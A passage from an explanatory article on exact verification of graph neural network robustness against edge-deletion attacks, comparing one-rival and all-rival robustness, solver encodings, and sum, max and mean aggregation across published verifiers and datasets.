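where d is the number of edges at the node, D is the largest number at any node in the graph, and s is a setting they called the local attack strength. With s = 2, the attacker can change edges only at nodes that have D or D − 1 edges, and 60% of the instances were weakly robust. With s = 3 this fell to 27%, and with s = 4 to 10%. (They excluded instances on which their solvers disagreed.) A figure for weak robustness on ENZYMES therefore means little without the local budget. They didn't test general robustness in these experiments, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

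### How far to trust the counts

Lu and colleagues also ran two earlier verifiers on the same problems. One of them, by Liu and colleagues, uses a quite different method from RobLight's. On Cora with one deletion, it and RobLight each found 194 failures of the weak property. It found 575 failures of the general property, and RobLight found 582. Liu and colleagues' verifier timed out on several hundred papers for each property, so it could easily have missed the other seven.

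The tool of Hojny and colleagues reported 2,541 papers as weakly robust, while RobLight, which solved all 2,708, reported 2,514. The two tools must therefore contradict each other on at least 27 papers. RobLight is more likely to be right about these, because it reports "not robust" only after running the network on a specific altered graph and confirming that the prediction fails. A difference of 27 papers is small compared with the gap of 388.

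### Other rivals, larger networks and other data

A different rule for choosing the rival could have given a very different gap. Each of the 2,302 or more Cora instances in the gap must fail against at least one of the five rivals that the rule skipped. If Lu and colleagues had also tried the classes two to six numbers on, each as a separate rule, at least one of those five rules would have found 461 or more failures. One of them might even have found nearly all of the roughly 4,000 vulnerable instances, leaving almost no gap. The published totals don't narrow this range, and the paper doesn't give results for the runner-up.

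The measurements also cover only sum aggregation, because Lu and colleagues tested networks with max and mean only for general robustness. On the node datasets, they cover only deletions. An attacker who can add edges could connect a paper to others from any topic, which might make more of the rivals dangerous. The tables also don't show how much the counts would vary if the same network were retrained from a different random start. This matters most for the small datasets, since ten pages make up more than 5% of Cornell or Texas.

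Network size is a more serious limit. Lu and colleagues know of no tool that has reported exact results for graph networks with more than four layers or more than 32 values per node in hidden layers. Whether the gap grows or shrinks in larger networks is therefore an open question. The same is true for fraud detection, power grids and other areas where a wrong prediction would do more harm than misclassifying a paper.

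No other 2026 study seems to have repeated the comparison. Tumlin and colleagues also verified networks for three power-grid tasks, but they didn't set out to compare robustness against one rival with robustness against all rivals.

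## How is each property put to a solver, and what does it cost?

Cora has seven classes, so verifying general robustness means checking six other classes for each paper, while weak robustness involves only one. In published measurements, checking all six takes much less than six times as long as checking one, and over a whole dataset, verifying general robustness is often faster. Researchers therefore have less reason to settle for weak robustness than the number of classes would suggest.

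Hojny et al. and Liu et al. both translate the verification question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Lu et al. wrote their own search instead.

### A graph as a list of constraints

Take the earlier example of a node with three neighbours, where one deletion changes the prediction from A to C. Each of the three edges gets a variable, a₁, a₂ or a₃, which is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if the attacker deletes it. A neighbour contributes to the scores only if its edge is present, so the scores are

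A = 3 + 8a₁ + 8a₂
B = 2a₂ + 2a₃
C = 6a₂ + 6a₃

and a budget of one deletion is one more linear constraint:

(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂) + (1 − a₃) ≤ 1.

For a missing edge that the attacker may add, the edge variable counts as the flip. Global and local budgets both limit sums of these flips. Attributes are simpler, since each one becomes a variable with a lower and an upper limit. Hojny and colleagues point out that if only attributes can change, a round of message passing is an ordinary network layer, and edge variables are not needed.

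The example is easy because the neighbours' contributions are fixed numbers. In a deeper network, a neighbour's value depends on its own edges, so it is a variable too. The sum then contains products of two variables, an edge and a value, which linear constraints can't express directly. The standard solution is to introduce a new variable p for each product. If the neighbour's value x always lies between L and U, four constraints are enough:

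L·a ≤ p ≤ U·a
x − U·(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ x − L·(1 − a)

When a is 0, the first line forces p to be 0, and the second line is true whatever x is. When a is 1, the second line forces p to equal x, and the first line adds nothing. These are called big-M constraints, after the large constant M (here L or U) that makes a constraint harmless when it shouldn't apply.

ReLU needs similar treatment. Write y for the number that goes into the ReLU, h for the number that comes out, and L and U for the limits on y. A yes/no variable z records whether the ReLU lets y through:

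h ≥ 0 and h ≥ y
h ≤ U·z
h ≤ y − L·(1 − z)

h equals y if z is 1 and equals 0 if z is 0. When the limits on y rule out a change of sign, z is fixed and the problem has one fewer yes/no variable.

These variables add up. Liu and colleagues calculate that their encoding has at most 5N²D real-valued variables and N² yes/no variables for edges. N is the number of nodes within reach, and D is the total number of values that a node has across all layers. For a Cora paper with 50 papers within reach, the limits are 18.8 million and 2,500. An actual problem is far smaller, because only a few of the possible pairs of papers have a citation between them. (These constraints are for sum aggregation, and max and mean need some extra ones.)

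### Why tight bounds matter

Solvers handle such problems by branch and bound. They first relax the problem by letting the yes/no variables take fractional values. As with the incomplete verifiers described earlier, this gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the bound doesn't settle the question, the solver picks a yes/no variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats the process in each.

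The tightness of the relaxed problem depends on the bounds L and U. Hojny and colleagues give an example in which the attacker has a budget of up to three changes to a node's connections. If the verifier ignores this budget, it can only bound the node's next value between −9 and 9. Using the budget raises the lower bound to −4. After the solver fixes four of the connections, the range narrows to between −1 and 4.

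Suppose a ReLU has one of these ranges and its input y is exactly 0. The true output is 0 as well. But if z can be a fraction, the constraints allow any output up to −LU/(U − L):

| What the verifier takes into account | Range of y | Largest output allowed at y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither budget nor settled edges | −9 to 9 | 4.5 |
| The budget | −4 to 9 | 2.8 |
| The budget and four settled edges | −1 to 4 | 0.8 |

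Errors like this occur at many ReLUs at once and can produce an apparent attack that would fail on the real network. The solver then has to branch until it rules out the false attack.

Hojny and colleagues measured the benefit on ENZYMES, with the attacker limited to nodes that have the most edges or one fewer. Using the budget to tighten the bounds cut the average time of SCIP, an open-source solver, from 606 to 231 seconds and let it solve 252 more of the 5,915 instances within two hours. Gurobi, a commercial solver, was already faster and improved less, from 86 to 75 seconds.

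On MUTAG, the tighter bounds raised Gurobi's average solving time from 35 to 60 seconds, but on the 44 robust instances they cut it from 162 to 74 seconds. Hojny and colleagues explain that most MUTAG graphs are not robust, so the solver only needs to find an attack. Good bounds are mainly useful for proving robustness and don't help much with finding attacks.

### The constraint that separates the two properties

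So far, the encoding is the same for weak and general robustness. The difference comes at the very end.

For weak robustness, the solver minimises one margin. In the example, the margin of A over B is 3 + 8a₁ + 6a₂ − 2a₃, and its minimum within the budget is 7. The margin of A over C is 3 + 8a₁ + 2a₂ − 6a₃, which falls to −1 when a₁ is 0.

Hojny and colleagues stop the solver as soon as it finds an input with a negative margin, which is an attack, or as soon as its lower bound on the margin is positive, which proves robustness. They don't need the exact minimum, because the verdict is the same whether the worst-case margin is 0.4 or 3.1.

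One of two ways to extend this to general robustness is to solve a separate problem for each of the C − 1 rivals, changing only the margin to be minimised. A proof requires all C − 1 results, but the process ends as soon as an attack succeeds for one rival.

Liu and colleagues' verifier, GNNev, instead asks a single question. It adds the constraint

max over all k ≠ c of s_k ≥ s_c

and asks the solver whether any permitted input satisfies it. The maximum reaches s_c if at least one rival does, so a solution is an attack by some rival, and the absence of a solution proves general robustness. In the example, the solver would find a₁ = 0 and a₂ = a₃ = 1, where C has 12 points and A has 11.

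A solver can express this maximum by adding a yes/no variable for each rival to select which score to compare with s_c. These variables make the problem somewhat larger, but the solver encodes the network only once and can reuse what it derives about the network for every rival. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether this is faster than solving a separate problem for each rival.

### The competition's format

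The annual verification competition requires the all-rivals form for robustness. Ladner and colleagues explain that each competition file describes a counterexample as a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative can contain several conditions joined by "and". A robustness file must have an alternative for every class other than the right one. Two of the 2026 benchmarks use image classifiers with 100 and 200 classes, so their files need 99 and 199 alternatives. Tools had 100 seconds per image to find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

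If a file joined the alternatives with "and" instead of "or", it would state a property even weaker than weak robustness, because a counterexample would have to raise every rival above the predicted class at the same time. In the three-neighbour example, deleting the first edge gives A, B and C scores of 11, 4 and 12. C has overtaken A but B hasn't, so this wouldn't count as a counterexample. No other single deletion would count either, so a verifier would correctly report that the property holds, although the attacker can change the prediction.

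The format can also express weak robustness, as a file with a single alternative, but that file wouldn't meet the competition's requirement for a robustness property.

The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks. For most problems, it combines fast bound calculations with its own branching. Lu and colleagues applied a similar approach to graphs.

### Solving from the last layer backwards

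Most of the encoding for a node describes nodes several steps away, because the number of nodes within reach usually grows with every step. GNNev leaves these distant nodes out for as long as it can.

GNNev first computes lower and upper bounds for every value in the network, layer by layer from the input. It then gives the solver only the last layer and the final constraint. The neighbours' values can be anything within their bounds, including combinations that no permitted graph could produce. If no other class can match the predicted class's score even then, the node is robust and GNNev stops. Otherwise it adds the constraints for the previous layer and runs the solver again. Once it has added every layer, the problem is complete and any solution is a real attack.

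Each partial problem allows everything the complete problem allows, and more. An early proof is therefore valid, but an early solution proves nothing because it may depend on one of the impossible combinations. The solver keeps the extra constraints it has derived between rounds, so it doesn't have to start over.

Liu and colleagues compared this with solving the complete problem at once, on three-layer networks with sum aggregation and two deletions allowed. On Cora, working backwards reduced the average time from 9.21 to 7.84 seconds. It was faster for 1,467 of the 1,943 robust papers but only 276 of the other 765. This makes sense because a paper that isn't robust has a solution in every round, so GNNev can't stop before it reaches the complete problem.

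The method saves less for graph classification. Even the first round has to include every node in the graph, so GNNev can postpone only layers.

### Searching with a quick test

Lu and colleagues' verifier, RobLight, starts by marking every fragile edge as undecided. It then applies a quick test that has two parts.

First, it runs the network on a single graph, which is the original graph plus any flips that the search has already made. If a rival wins, RobLight has found an attack. If not, it computes bounds on the scores that cover every way of settling the undecided edges. The node is robust if, for every rival k,

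the lowest possible s_c ≥ the highest possible s_k.

One version of the paper reverses this inequality, which would describe a node where the predicted class always loses. For weak robustness, RobLight needs this comparison only for the chosen rival.

If neither part gives an answer, the test returns "unknown" and RobLight splits the search on an undecided edge, which is flipped in one branch and unchanged in the other. Each flip uses one unit of the budget. When the budget runs out, only one graph is left in that branch, so RobLight can decide the branch by running the network on that graph.

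The search order greatly affects the running time. RobLight starts with the edges closest to the node, because they affect its scores the most. It tries flipping each edge before leaving it unchanged, since a flip is more likely to change the prediction and leaves a smaller budget to explore. It also stores values from earlier tests, so after a flip it recomputes only the part of the network that the flip affects.

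In the worst case, a search over 20 undecided edges needs about 2.1 million tests. On Cora, with sum aggregation and a budget of ten, Lu and colleagues found that the number of tests grew much more slowly. At the average rate they report, 20 edges would take about 70 tests. On the problems that every version of RobLight could solve, the full version took an average of 0.002 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for a version without any optimisations.

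Using the budget to tighten the bounds made SCIP more than twice as fast on ENZYMES but had almost no effect on RobLight. Lu and colleagues suggest that the benefit is small and that the tighter bounds take longer to compute. RobLight's tests are so quick that running a few more may take no longer than computing better bounds.

### One rival or all of them

In the worst case, verifying robustness against a single rival is no easier than against many. This follows from Lu and colleagues' proof that robustness is hard to verify, although they don't present it this way. They start from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the positive whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. They turn it into a graph in which each number is the value of a neighbour of one node, and another neighbour has minus the target as its value. The attacker can delete edges, and the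 network's prediction changes only if the remaining values add up to zero. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, the attacker has to delete the edge from 5. A verifier that was fast on every graph would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. The network in the proof has only two classes, so there is only one rival and the result applies to both properties.

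The results differ on real datasets. Lu and colleagues compared running times for the two properties with a budget of ten deletions, using only instances that had the same verdict for both. The table gives average times in seconds, with the weak property before the arrow and the general one after it.

| Dataset | RobLight, robust | RobLight, not robust | GNNev, robust | GNNev, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
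| Cora | 0.38 → 1.02 | 1.58 → 0.06 | 6.31 → 10.44 | 22.02 → 25.01 |
| CiteSeer | 0.19 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 7.63 → 12.90 | 22.84 → 26.55 |
| Cornell | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 13.34 → 8.62 | 12.73 → 11.17 |
| Texas | 0.02 → 0.02 | 1.61 → 0.01 | 0.93 → 1.09 | 13.28 → 19.19 |
| Wisconsin | 0.08 → 0.22 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 6.08 → 8.80 | 30.86 → 30.47 |

On Cora, RobLight took 2.7 times as long to prove general robustness as weak robustness, and GNNev took 1.7 times as long. Neither ratio is close to six, and a few slow cases inflate both. With the shifted geometric mean, which gives such cases less weight, the ratios are about 1.8 and 1.2.

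Proofs get harder when the verifier has to rule out more rival classes. In the three-neighbour example with one deletion, A scores at least 11, B at most 4 and C at most 12. RobLight's first test is enough if B is the only rival, but it returns "unknown" if C is also a rival, because C's highest possible score is above A's lowest.

Suppose that the attacker can't delete the edge from the first neighbour, which supports only A. The node is then generally robust, but proving this takes two more tests. If the attacker deletes the second neighbour's edge, the budget is used up and A beats C by 11 to 6. If that edge stays, A has 19 points and C has at most 12. RobLight needs three tests to prove general robustness and one to prove weak robustness against B.

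Finding an attack can be easier for general robustness than for weak robustness. To refute weak robustness, RobLight has to find a set of deletions that lets one particular rival class win, whereas for general robustness it can stop at the first set that lets any rival win, which it often finds after a few flips. This may explain why its average time on Cora fell from 1.58 seconds for weak robustness to 0.06 seconds for general robustness.

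GNNev doesn't get the same benefit because it has to build the complete problem before it can confirm an attack, however many rivals could win. The maximum over the rivals also makes that problem slightly harder. Lu and colleagues describe GNNev's times on non-robust instances as roughly unchanged, although on Texas they rose by 45%. Its time for robust pages on Cornell fell, against the pattern, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

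The comparison leaves out instances that are weakly but not generally robust. For these, a verifier must prove the weak property but only needs to find an attack to refute the general one. Including them changes the result, and RobLight takes less time on average for the general property on both Cora and ENZYMES. Across all four budgets on Cora, it averaged 0.36 seconds for the weak property and 0.22 for the general one. On ENZYMES, where almost every graph is vulnerable to some rival, the averages were 15.9 and 3.7 seconds.

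These averages cover only the instances that RobLight solved, but timeouts were also rarer for the general property. GNNev also solved more instances for the general property than for the weak one on all five node datasets. On Cora, it solved 8,122 of 10,832 instances for the general property and 7,509 for the weak one. GNNev reached a verdict in time for about 84% of the Cora instances that RobLight found non-robust, which need only an attack, but for only about two-thirds of the robust ones.

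Three-layer networks may give a different result. With two deletions allowed, GNNev took an average of 5.12 seconds per Cora paper in Liu and colleagues' one-rival experiment and 7.84 seconds in their later test of the backwards method. On CiteSeer, the averages were 6.84 and 10.09 seconds. GNNev solved every paper in all four cases, so timeouts can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues don't say which property the later test used, but it was probably general robustness, because the test found 1,943 robust Cora papers instead of 2,404. If so, general robustness took about 50% longer to verify than weak robustness.

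These measurements don't include the tool that introduced the one-rival objective, because Hojny and colleagues never gave it an all-rivals version. Running it once per rival could take a lot of computation for a robust ENZYMES graph. But most ENZYMES graphs in Lu and colleagues' tests were not robust, and for those the tool could stop at the first rival that wins.

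## How do sum, max and mean change the verification problem?

The constraints described so far are for networks in which each node sums its neighbours' values. If the nodes take the maximum or mean instead, the definitions of weak and general robustness stay the same, but the verifier needs different constraints and bounds. Hojny and colleagues' tool handles only sum. Liu and colleagues' GNNev was the first exact verifier to handle all three functions, which RobLight also handles.

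### A constraint for each function

As before, let a₁, …, aₙ be the edge variables of a node's n possible neighbours, and p₁, …, pₙ the products of these variables and the neighbours' values. Let g be the aggregate. For sum, the constraint is

g = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

This is linear, so sum needs nothing beyond the big-M constraints that define the products.

For max, the solver has to work out which neighbour has the largest value. A standard encoding adds a yes/no variable yᵢ for each neighbour and a large constant M:

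g ≥ pᵢ for every i
g ≤ pᵢ + M·(1 − yᵢ) for every i
y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ = 1

The first line makes g at least as large as every product, and the other two make it equal to one of them. The solver must choose the neighbour with the largest value separately for each attribute, because it may differ between attributes. With 32 attributes and five neighbours, this adds 160 yes/no variables for one node in one layer. Liu and colleagues use Gurobi's built-in maximum constraint to handle this.

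Maximums also complicate verification in image networks, where a max-pooling layer takes the largest value in a fixed window. Xiao and colleagues replace the maximum with linear upper and lower bounds. If one input's lowest possible value is at least as high as every other input's highest, the maximum equals that input. Otherwise they need a looser upper bound. The first case is less useful in graphs, where the attacker may be able to delete neighbours. If three neighbours have values between 0 and 1, between 2 and 3, and between 3 and 5, the maximum is guaranteed to equal the third neighbour's value only if the attacker can't delete that neighbour.

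For mean, the number of neighbours is itself a variable, d = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ, and the constraint is

d·g = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The left side multiplies two variables. One way to make it linear is to split it into a₁·g + a₂·g + … + aₙ·g. Each term is a yes/no variable times an ordinary one, so the four big-M constraints for an edge and a value also work here.

The difficulty comes from the changing number of neighbours, d, not from averaging. If the attacker can change only attributes, d is known and the mean is linear. Hojny and colleagues similarly note that, in networks that classify whole graphs, averaging the final values of all the nodes is linear because the attacker can't change the number of nodes.

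### Absent neighbours and negative values

An attacker may be able to delete every neighbour a node has, in which case the aggregate should be 0. For sum this happens automatically. For mean, the constraint becomes 0·g = 0, which is true for any g, so the solver could invent a message from nobody and report a false attack. Liu and colleagues prevent this with one more constraint:

−M·d ≤ g ≤ M·d

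If d is 0, this constraint forces g to be 0. If the node has any neighbours, M is large enough that the constraint has no effect.

GNNev's constraint for max, as printed, gives the wrong result when a node's remaining neighbours all have negative values. It assigns every absent neighbour a product of 0 and takes the maximum over all the products, including those zeros, so the result is 0 instead of the true maximum.

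For example, suppose a node has two neighbours with values −3 and −1, the attacker can delete only the second, and the margin over the only rival is 2 + g. The maximum is −1, so the margin starts at 1. Deleting the second neighbour lowers the true maximum to −3 and the margin to −1, so the attack succeeds. But under the printed constraint, the deletion raises g to 0 and the margin to 2, so the verifier would wrongly answer "robust". GNNev's bounds correctly limit g to between −3 and −1, but this rules out g = 0, so the solver would discard the deletion as impossible and still miss the attack.

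The encoding is therefore exact only if the values are non-negative. This is always true after the first layer, because ReLU removes negative numbers, so only the original attributes matter. Cora's attributes record which words appear in a paper and Yelp's lie between 0 and 1, so neither dataset is affected. Amazon's attributes are a mixture, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether any are negative. Rescaling attributes to have an average of zero, which is common in machine learning, would introduce negative values and make the encoding inexact. One solution is to give absent neighbours a value at least as low as any neighbour can have, and to treat the empty neighbourhood as a separate case.

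Lu and colleagues' upper bound for max has a similar gap. If every edge is undecided and every neighbour's value is negative, deleting all the edges raises the maximum to 0, but their formula gives only the largest of the negative values.

### How far one change can move the result

Both verifiers rely on bounds for every value in the network, and the aggregation function determines how to calculate them. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a node that has one fixed neighbour with range [0, 1]. With a budget of one change, the attacker can delete one of two other neighbours, with ranges [2, 3] and [3, 5], or insert one of two new ones, with ranges [−3, 4] and [−2, 2]. Liu and colleagues work out the bounds for max and mean, and the same reasoning gives those for sum.

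| Change | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 9 | 3 to 5 | 1.67 to 3 |
| Delete [2, 3] | 3 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Delete [3, 5] | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Insert [−3, 4] | 2 to 13 | 3 to 5 | 0.5 to 3.25 |
| Insert [−2, 2] | 3 to 11 | 3 to 5 | 0.75 to 2.75 |
| At most one of these | 2 to 13 | 2 to 5 | 0.5 to 3.25 |

Listing every combination of changes would take too long with larger budgets, but each function has a shortcut.

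For sum, each change the attacker makes moves a bound by a fixed amount, regardless of the other changes. To find the lower bound, the verifier starts from 5, the total of the current neighbours' lower bounds. Deleting a neighbour subtracts its lower bound, and inserting one adds its lower bound. The verifier applies the changes that reduce the total the most, up to the budget. To find the upper bound, it does the same with the neighbours' upper bounds, but applies the changes that increase the total the most.

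For max, inserting a neighbour can't lower the result unless the node would otherwise have no neighbours. An attacker who wants a low maximum should therefore delete the neighbours with the highest values. With a budget of s deletions, the lower bound is the larger of the highest lower bound among the fixed neighbours and the (s + 1)th highest among the deletable ones. Here those values are 0 and 2, so the lower bound is 2. The upper bound is the highest upper bound of any neighbour, present or insertable.

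Mean is harder because every change also alters the number of neighbours. Dividing the bounds for the sum by the possible numbers of neighbours can combine a sum and a number of neighbours that cannot occur together. For example, a maximum sum of 13 and a minimum of two neighbours would give a mean of 6.5, but the sum reaches 13 only when there are four neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead fix how many neighbours the attacker deletes and inserts. The number of neighbours is then known, so the best choice is to use those with the highest (or lowest) bounds. A budget of one allows three combinations of deletions and insertions, and a budget of ten allows 66.

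With mean aggregation, the verifier doesn't have to check every combination of inserted neighbours. If the attacker inserts neighbours in descending order of value, the mean rises as long as each new value is above the current mean, and falls afterwards. The verifier can therefore search for the peak instead of trying every number of insertions.

Without a budget, the ranges in the example would be −5 to 15 for sum, 0 to 5 for max and −1.67 to 3.33 for mean. Liu and colleagues report that their lower bound for max is 5 higher than the −3 given by a cruder method. Of that improvement, 3 comes from taking the fixed neighbour into account, because its value can't fall below 0 and so neither can the maximum. The budget adds the other 2.

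### Two formulas to correct before using them

Liu and colleagues' printed bounds for sum are looser than necessary. When a neighbour is deleted, their lower-bound formula subtracts that neighbour's upper bound. In the example, it starts from 5 and subtracts 5 for the neighbour with range [3, 5], giving a minimum of 0. That neighbour contributed only 3 to the starting total, so the true minimum is 2. The upper-bound formula has the opposite mistake, subtracting the deleted neighbour's lower bound instead of its upper bound. Hojny and colleagues' original version is correct. A range that is too wide can slow a verifier down, but it can't produce a false proof.

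Lu and colleagues' printed lower bound for mean contains a more serious mistake. It takes the largest of several candidate means when it should take the smallest. Suppose a node has a fixed neighbour with value 4 and two undecided neighbours with values 1 and 10. The attacker can lower the mean to 2.5 by keeping only the 4 and the 1. The candidates are 2.5 and 5, and the printed formula gives 5. A verifier that used this bound would exclude the attacker's best option and could "prove" something false. The formulas for both bounds also omit the case in which the attacker keeps none of the undecided neighbours.

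These seem to be mistakes in the paper, not in RobLight. Lu and colleagues ran both verifiers on the same networks with mean aggregation. With one deletion allowed, GNNev found attacks on 525 Cora papers, and RobLight, which solved every paper, found 535. If RobLight used the faulty bound, it would probably have certified some papers that GNNev could attack, and its count would tend to be lower. RobLight also found at least as many attacks as GNNev on the other four node datasets.

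### The three-neighbour example under max and mean

In the earlier example, a node contributes (3, 0, 0) to the scores of classes A, B and C, and its neighbours contribute (8, 0, 0), (8, 2, 6) and (0, 2, 6). The table shows A's margin over C for each function, if the neighbours' values are these same numbers and the weights stay the same. (The margin over B is always larger.)

| Neighbour removed | Sum | Max | Mean |
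|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 4.33 |
| (8, 0, 0) | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| (8, 2, 6) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| (0, 2, 6) | 13 | 5 | 8 |

The worst margin is 5 with max and 1 with mean, so the node is generally robust with both, although it is only weakly robust with sum.

Max protects this node because two neighbours have an 8 for A and two have a 6 for C, so no single deletion changes either maximum. Mean also protects it. If the first neighbour is deleted, the other two give C 4 more points than A in total. With sum, this outweighs the 3 points that the node itself gives A. With mean, C's lead among the neighbours is halved to 2, so A stays ahead. Mean would not help if the node contributed nothing, because dividing by the number of neighbours never changes which class has the higher total.

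The protection fails with a budget of two. If the attacker deletes the first two neighbours, only (0, 2, 6) is left, so the sum, maximum and mean all equal it. The scores become (3, 2, 6) and C wins.

The results change again if an attacker can insert edges. Suppose the attacker can only connect the node to one new neighbour with values (0, 0, 12). With sum, C beats A by 24 to 19. With max, C wins by 12 to 11, because one high value is enough to replace the old maximum. With mean, the new neighbour is only one of four, and A stays ahead by 7 to 6. In this example, max withstands any single deletion but not this insertion, while mean withstands both. Other numbers would give a different ranking.

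### All three are hard in the worst case

Lu and colleagues prove that checking robustness is coNP-complete for sum, max and mean, so ruling out every attack is as hard as ruling out every solution to an NP-complete problem. The proofs all start from the subset-sum problem described earlier, in which the attacker must keep numbers that exactly cancel the target.

With sum, the network's first layer computes ReLU(total) and ReLU(−total). One of these is always 0 and the other is the size of the total, ignoring its sign. The second layer adds them together to get the score of class 2, while class 1 always scores 0.5. Since all the values are whole numbers, the total is either exactly 0 or at least 1 in size. Class 1 therefore wins only if the remaining values cancel out, which means that the attacker has solved the subset-sum problem. (The attacker could also reach 0 by deleting every edge,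 but the budget is one deletion too small for that.)

With mean, a small nonzero total could be mistaken for 0. For example, four neighbours with a total of 1 have a mean of 0.25, which is below class 1's score of 0.5. Lu and colleagues solve this by multiplying all the values by n + 1, where n is the length of the list. The mean is then either 0 or at least 1 in absolute value, and the rest of the proof is the same.

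Max needs a different network because it can't add neighbours' values together. Each number and the target has its own attribute, so taking the maximum never discards one neighbour's value because another's is larger. The first layer then lists the numbers that the attacker has kept, and the second layer adds them up with ordinary weights.

For sum and mean, one small fixed network is enough to make the problem hard. For max, the network has to grow with the list of numbers, because each new number needs another attribute. So Lu and colleagues' result doesn't show that robustness is hard to check for any particular network with max aggregation. Max may be easier in simple cases. If a node has n neighbours with d attributes each, every attribute's maximum is either one of n values or 0, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵈ possible results. With sum, there can be 2ⁿ. For one attribute and 20 neighbours,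 max gives at most 21 possible results, while sum can give about a million. This makes a fixed one-layer network with max easy to check when the only limit is the global budget, but it doesn't show whether deeper networks are easy to check too.

All three proofs use only two classes, so for max and mean too, checking one rival class is no easier in the worst case than checking all of them.

Proving a property for every possible graph is a separate problem. Its difficulty also depends on the aggregation function, as Sälzer (2026) notes in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*. For networks that use limited-precision numbers, however, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) adapts one method to sum, max and mean.

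### Max is slowest on the node datasets

Lu and colleagues timed both verifiers on general robustness for four-layer networks. The table gives the average seconds per solved instance across all four deletion budgets.

| Dataset | RobLight: sum | RobLight: max | RobLight: mean | GNNev: sum | GNNev: max | GNNev: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 23.27 | 93.64 | 24.00 |
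| CiteSeer | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 15.20 | 71.44 | 13.90 |
| Cornell | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 14.39 | 41.00 | 13.96 |
| Texas | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 10.42 | 48.44 | 14.67 |
| Wisconsin | 0.30 | 1.69 | 0.38 | 22.11 | 77.87 | 20.96 |

Both verifiers were slowest with max on every dataset. GNNev also solved the fewest instances with max, for example 7,092 on Cora compared with 7,473 with mean.

Liu and colleagues found that GNNev slowed down with max once the budget reached five deletions. They suggest that Gurobi handles its internal big-M constraints for the maximum inefficiently. When the attacker could add edges instead, GNNev solved every instance on Cora, Amazon and Yelp. On CiteSeer it failed only with max, leaving 2 papers unsolved at a budget of one, 78 at five and 152 at ten.

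RobLight doesn't use Gurobi, so it must be slower with max for another reason. Lu and colleagues point to an optimisation that works only for sum and mean. A layer normally aggregates the neighbours' values and then multiplies the result by the weights. Multiplying first gives the same answer with sum and mean, but can give a different one with max. For example, if two neighbours have values (5, 0) and (0, 5) and both weights are 1, taking the maximum first gives (5, 5) and a result of 10, while multiplying first gives 5 for each neighbour and a maximum of 5.

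Multiplying by the weights before aggregating can tighten the bounds. Suppose a node has one optional neighbour with values (5, 5), and the weights are 1 and −1. The neighbour contributes 0 whether it is present (5 − 5) or absent. If the verifier aggregates first, it bounds each of the two sums between 0 and 5, and therefore the result between −5 and 5. That range includes cases in which the neighbour is present for one attribute and absent for the other. Multiplying first gives the exact answer, 0. Liu and colleagues prove tight bounds for max and mean, but these have the same weakness because they are tight only for one attribute at a time.

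The new order also saves work. When a node's values change, RobLight multiplies them by the weights once and reuses the result for every node that receives them.

Lu and colleagues' tests with individual optimisations switched off suggest that reordering explains most of the difference between sum and max. On the Cora instances that every version could solve at a budget of ten, RobLight took an average of 0.002 seconds with sum and 0.022 with max. Without reordering, sum took 0.021 seconds, almost the same as max. On CiteSeer, removing reordering increased the time for sum from 0.001 to 0.037 seconds, compared with 0.033 for max. Most of the gain came from reducing the work in each test rather than from tighter bounds. On Cora, reordering made each test about six times faster but only slightly reduced the number of tests.

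The pattern is different for whole graphs, where RobLight was fastest with max. On ENZYMES it took an average of 0.52 seconds with max, 3.66 with sum and 8.60 with mean, and on MUTAG it took 0.01, 0.14 and 5.03. One reason is that very few of these graphs were robust with max, so RobLight could usually stop once it found an attack. But it was also fastest with max on the robust ENZYMES graphs, taking 2.18 seconds compared with 16.95 with sum.

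Max wasn't always the slowest in Liu and colleagues' experiments either. With three-layer networks and two deletions, GNNev averaged 19.81 seconds per Cora paper with max and 32.06 with mean. On CiteSeer, it averaged 28.47 seconds with max and 15.15 with mean. The averages for max probably leave out the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues also counted which version of GNNev was faster on each paper, and those counts omit 12 Cora papers and 101 CiteSeer papers for max, presumably because of timeouts, but none for the other functions.

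One weakness of sum is that its bounds widen quickly. Liu and colleagues allowed one deletion and measured the gap between the upper and lower bounds on each value just before ReLU, or on the final score in the last layer. The table shows the average gap in the third layer.

| Dataset | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 92 | 51 | 42 |
| CiteSeer | 52 | 33 | 26 |
| Amazon | 2,009 | 526 | 227 |
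| Yelp | 712 | 111 | 12 |

Adding up several uncertain values also adds up their uncertainty, and the next layer repeats this with the wider ranges. Taking the mean or the maximum doesn't have this effect. Liu and colleagues think this is why GNNev was slower with sum on Amazon and Yelp than on Cora and CiteSeer. Without the budget, the bounds would have been much worse, with an average gap for sum on Yelp of 7,880 instead of 712.

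### No function is consistently the most robust

Liu and colleagues conclude that networks with mean aggregation are the most vulnerable. Their charts show this for edge deletions on Cora, CiteSeer and Amazon, and for edge additions on Amazon. Lu and colleagues' results don't support this conclusion. The table shows how many instances RobLight proved generally robust.

| Dataset | Instances | Sum | Max | Mean |
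|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 6,824 | 7,096 | 6,873 |
| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 10,216 | 10,303 | 10,215 |
| Cornell | 732 | 327 | 390 | 440 |
| Texas | 732 | 305 | 548 | 412 |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 645 | 727 | 633 |
| MUTAG | 1,128 | 58 | 3 | 224 |
| ENZYMES | 3,600 | 160 | 115 | 280 |

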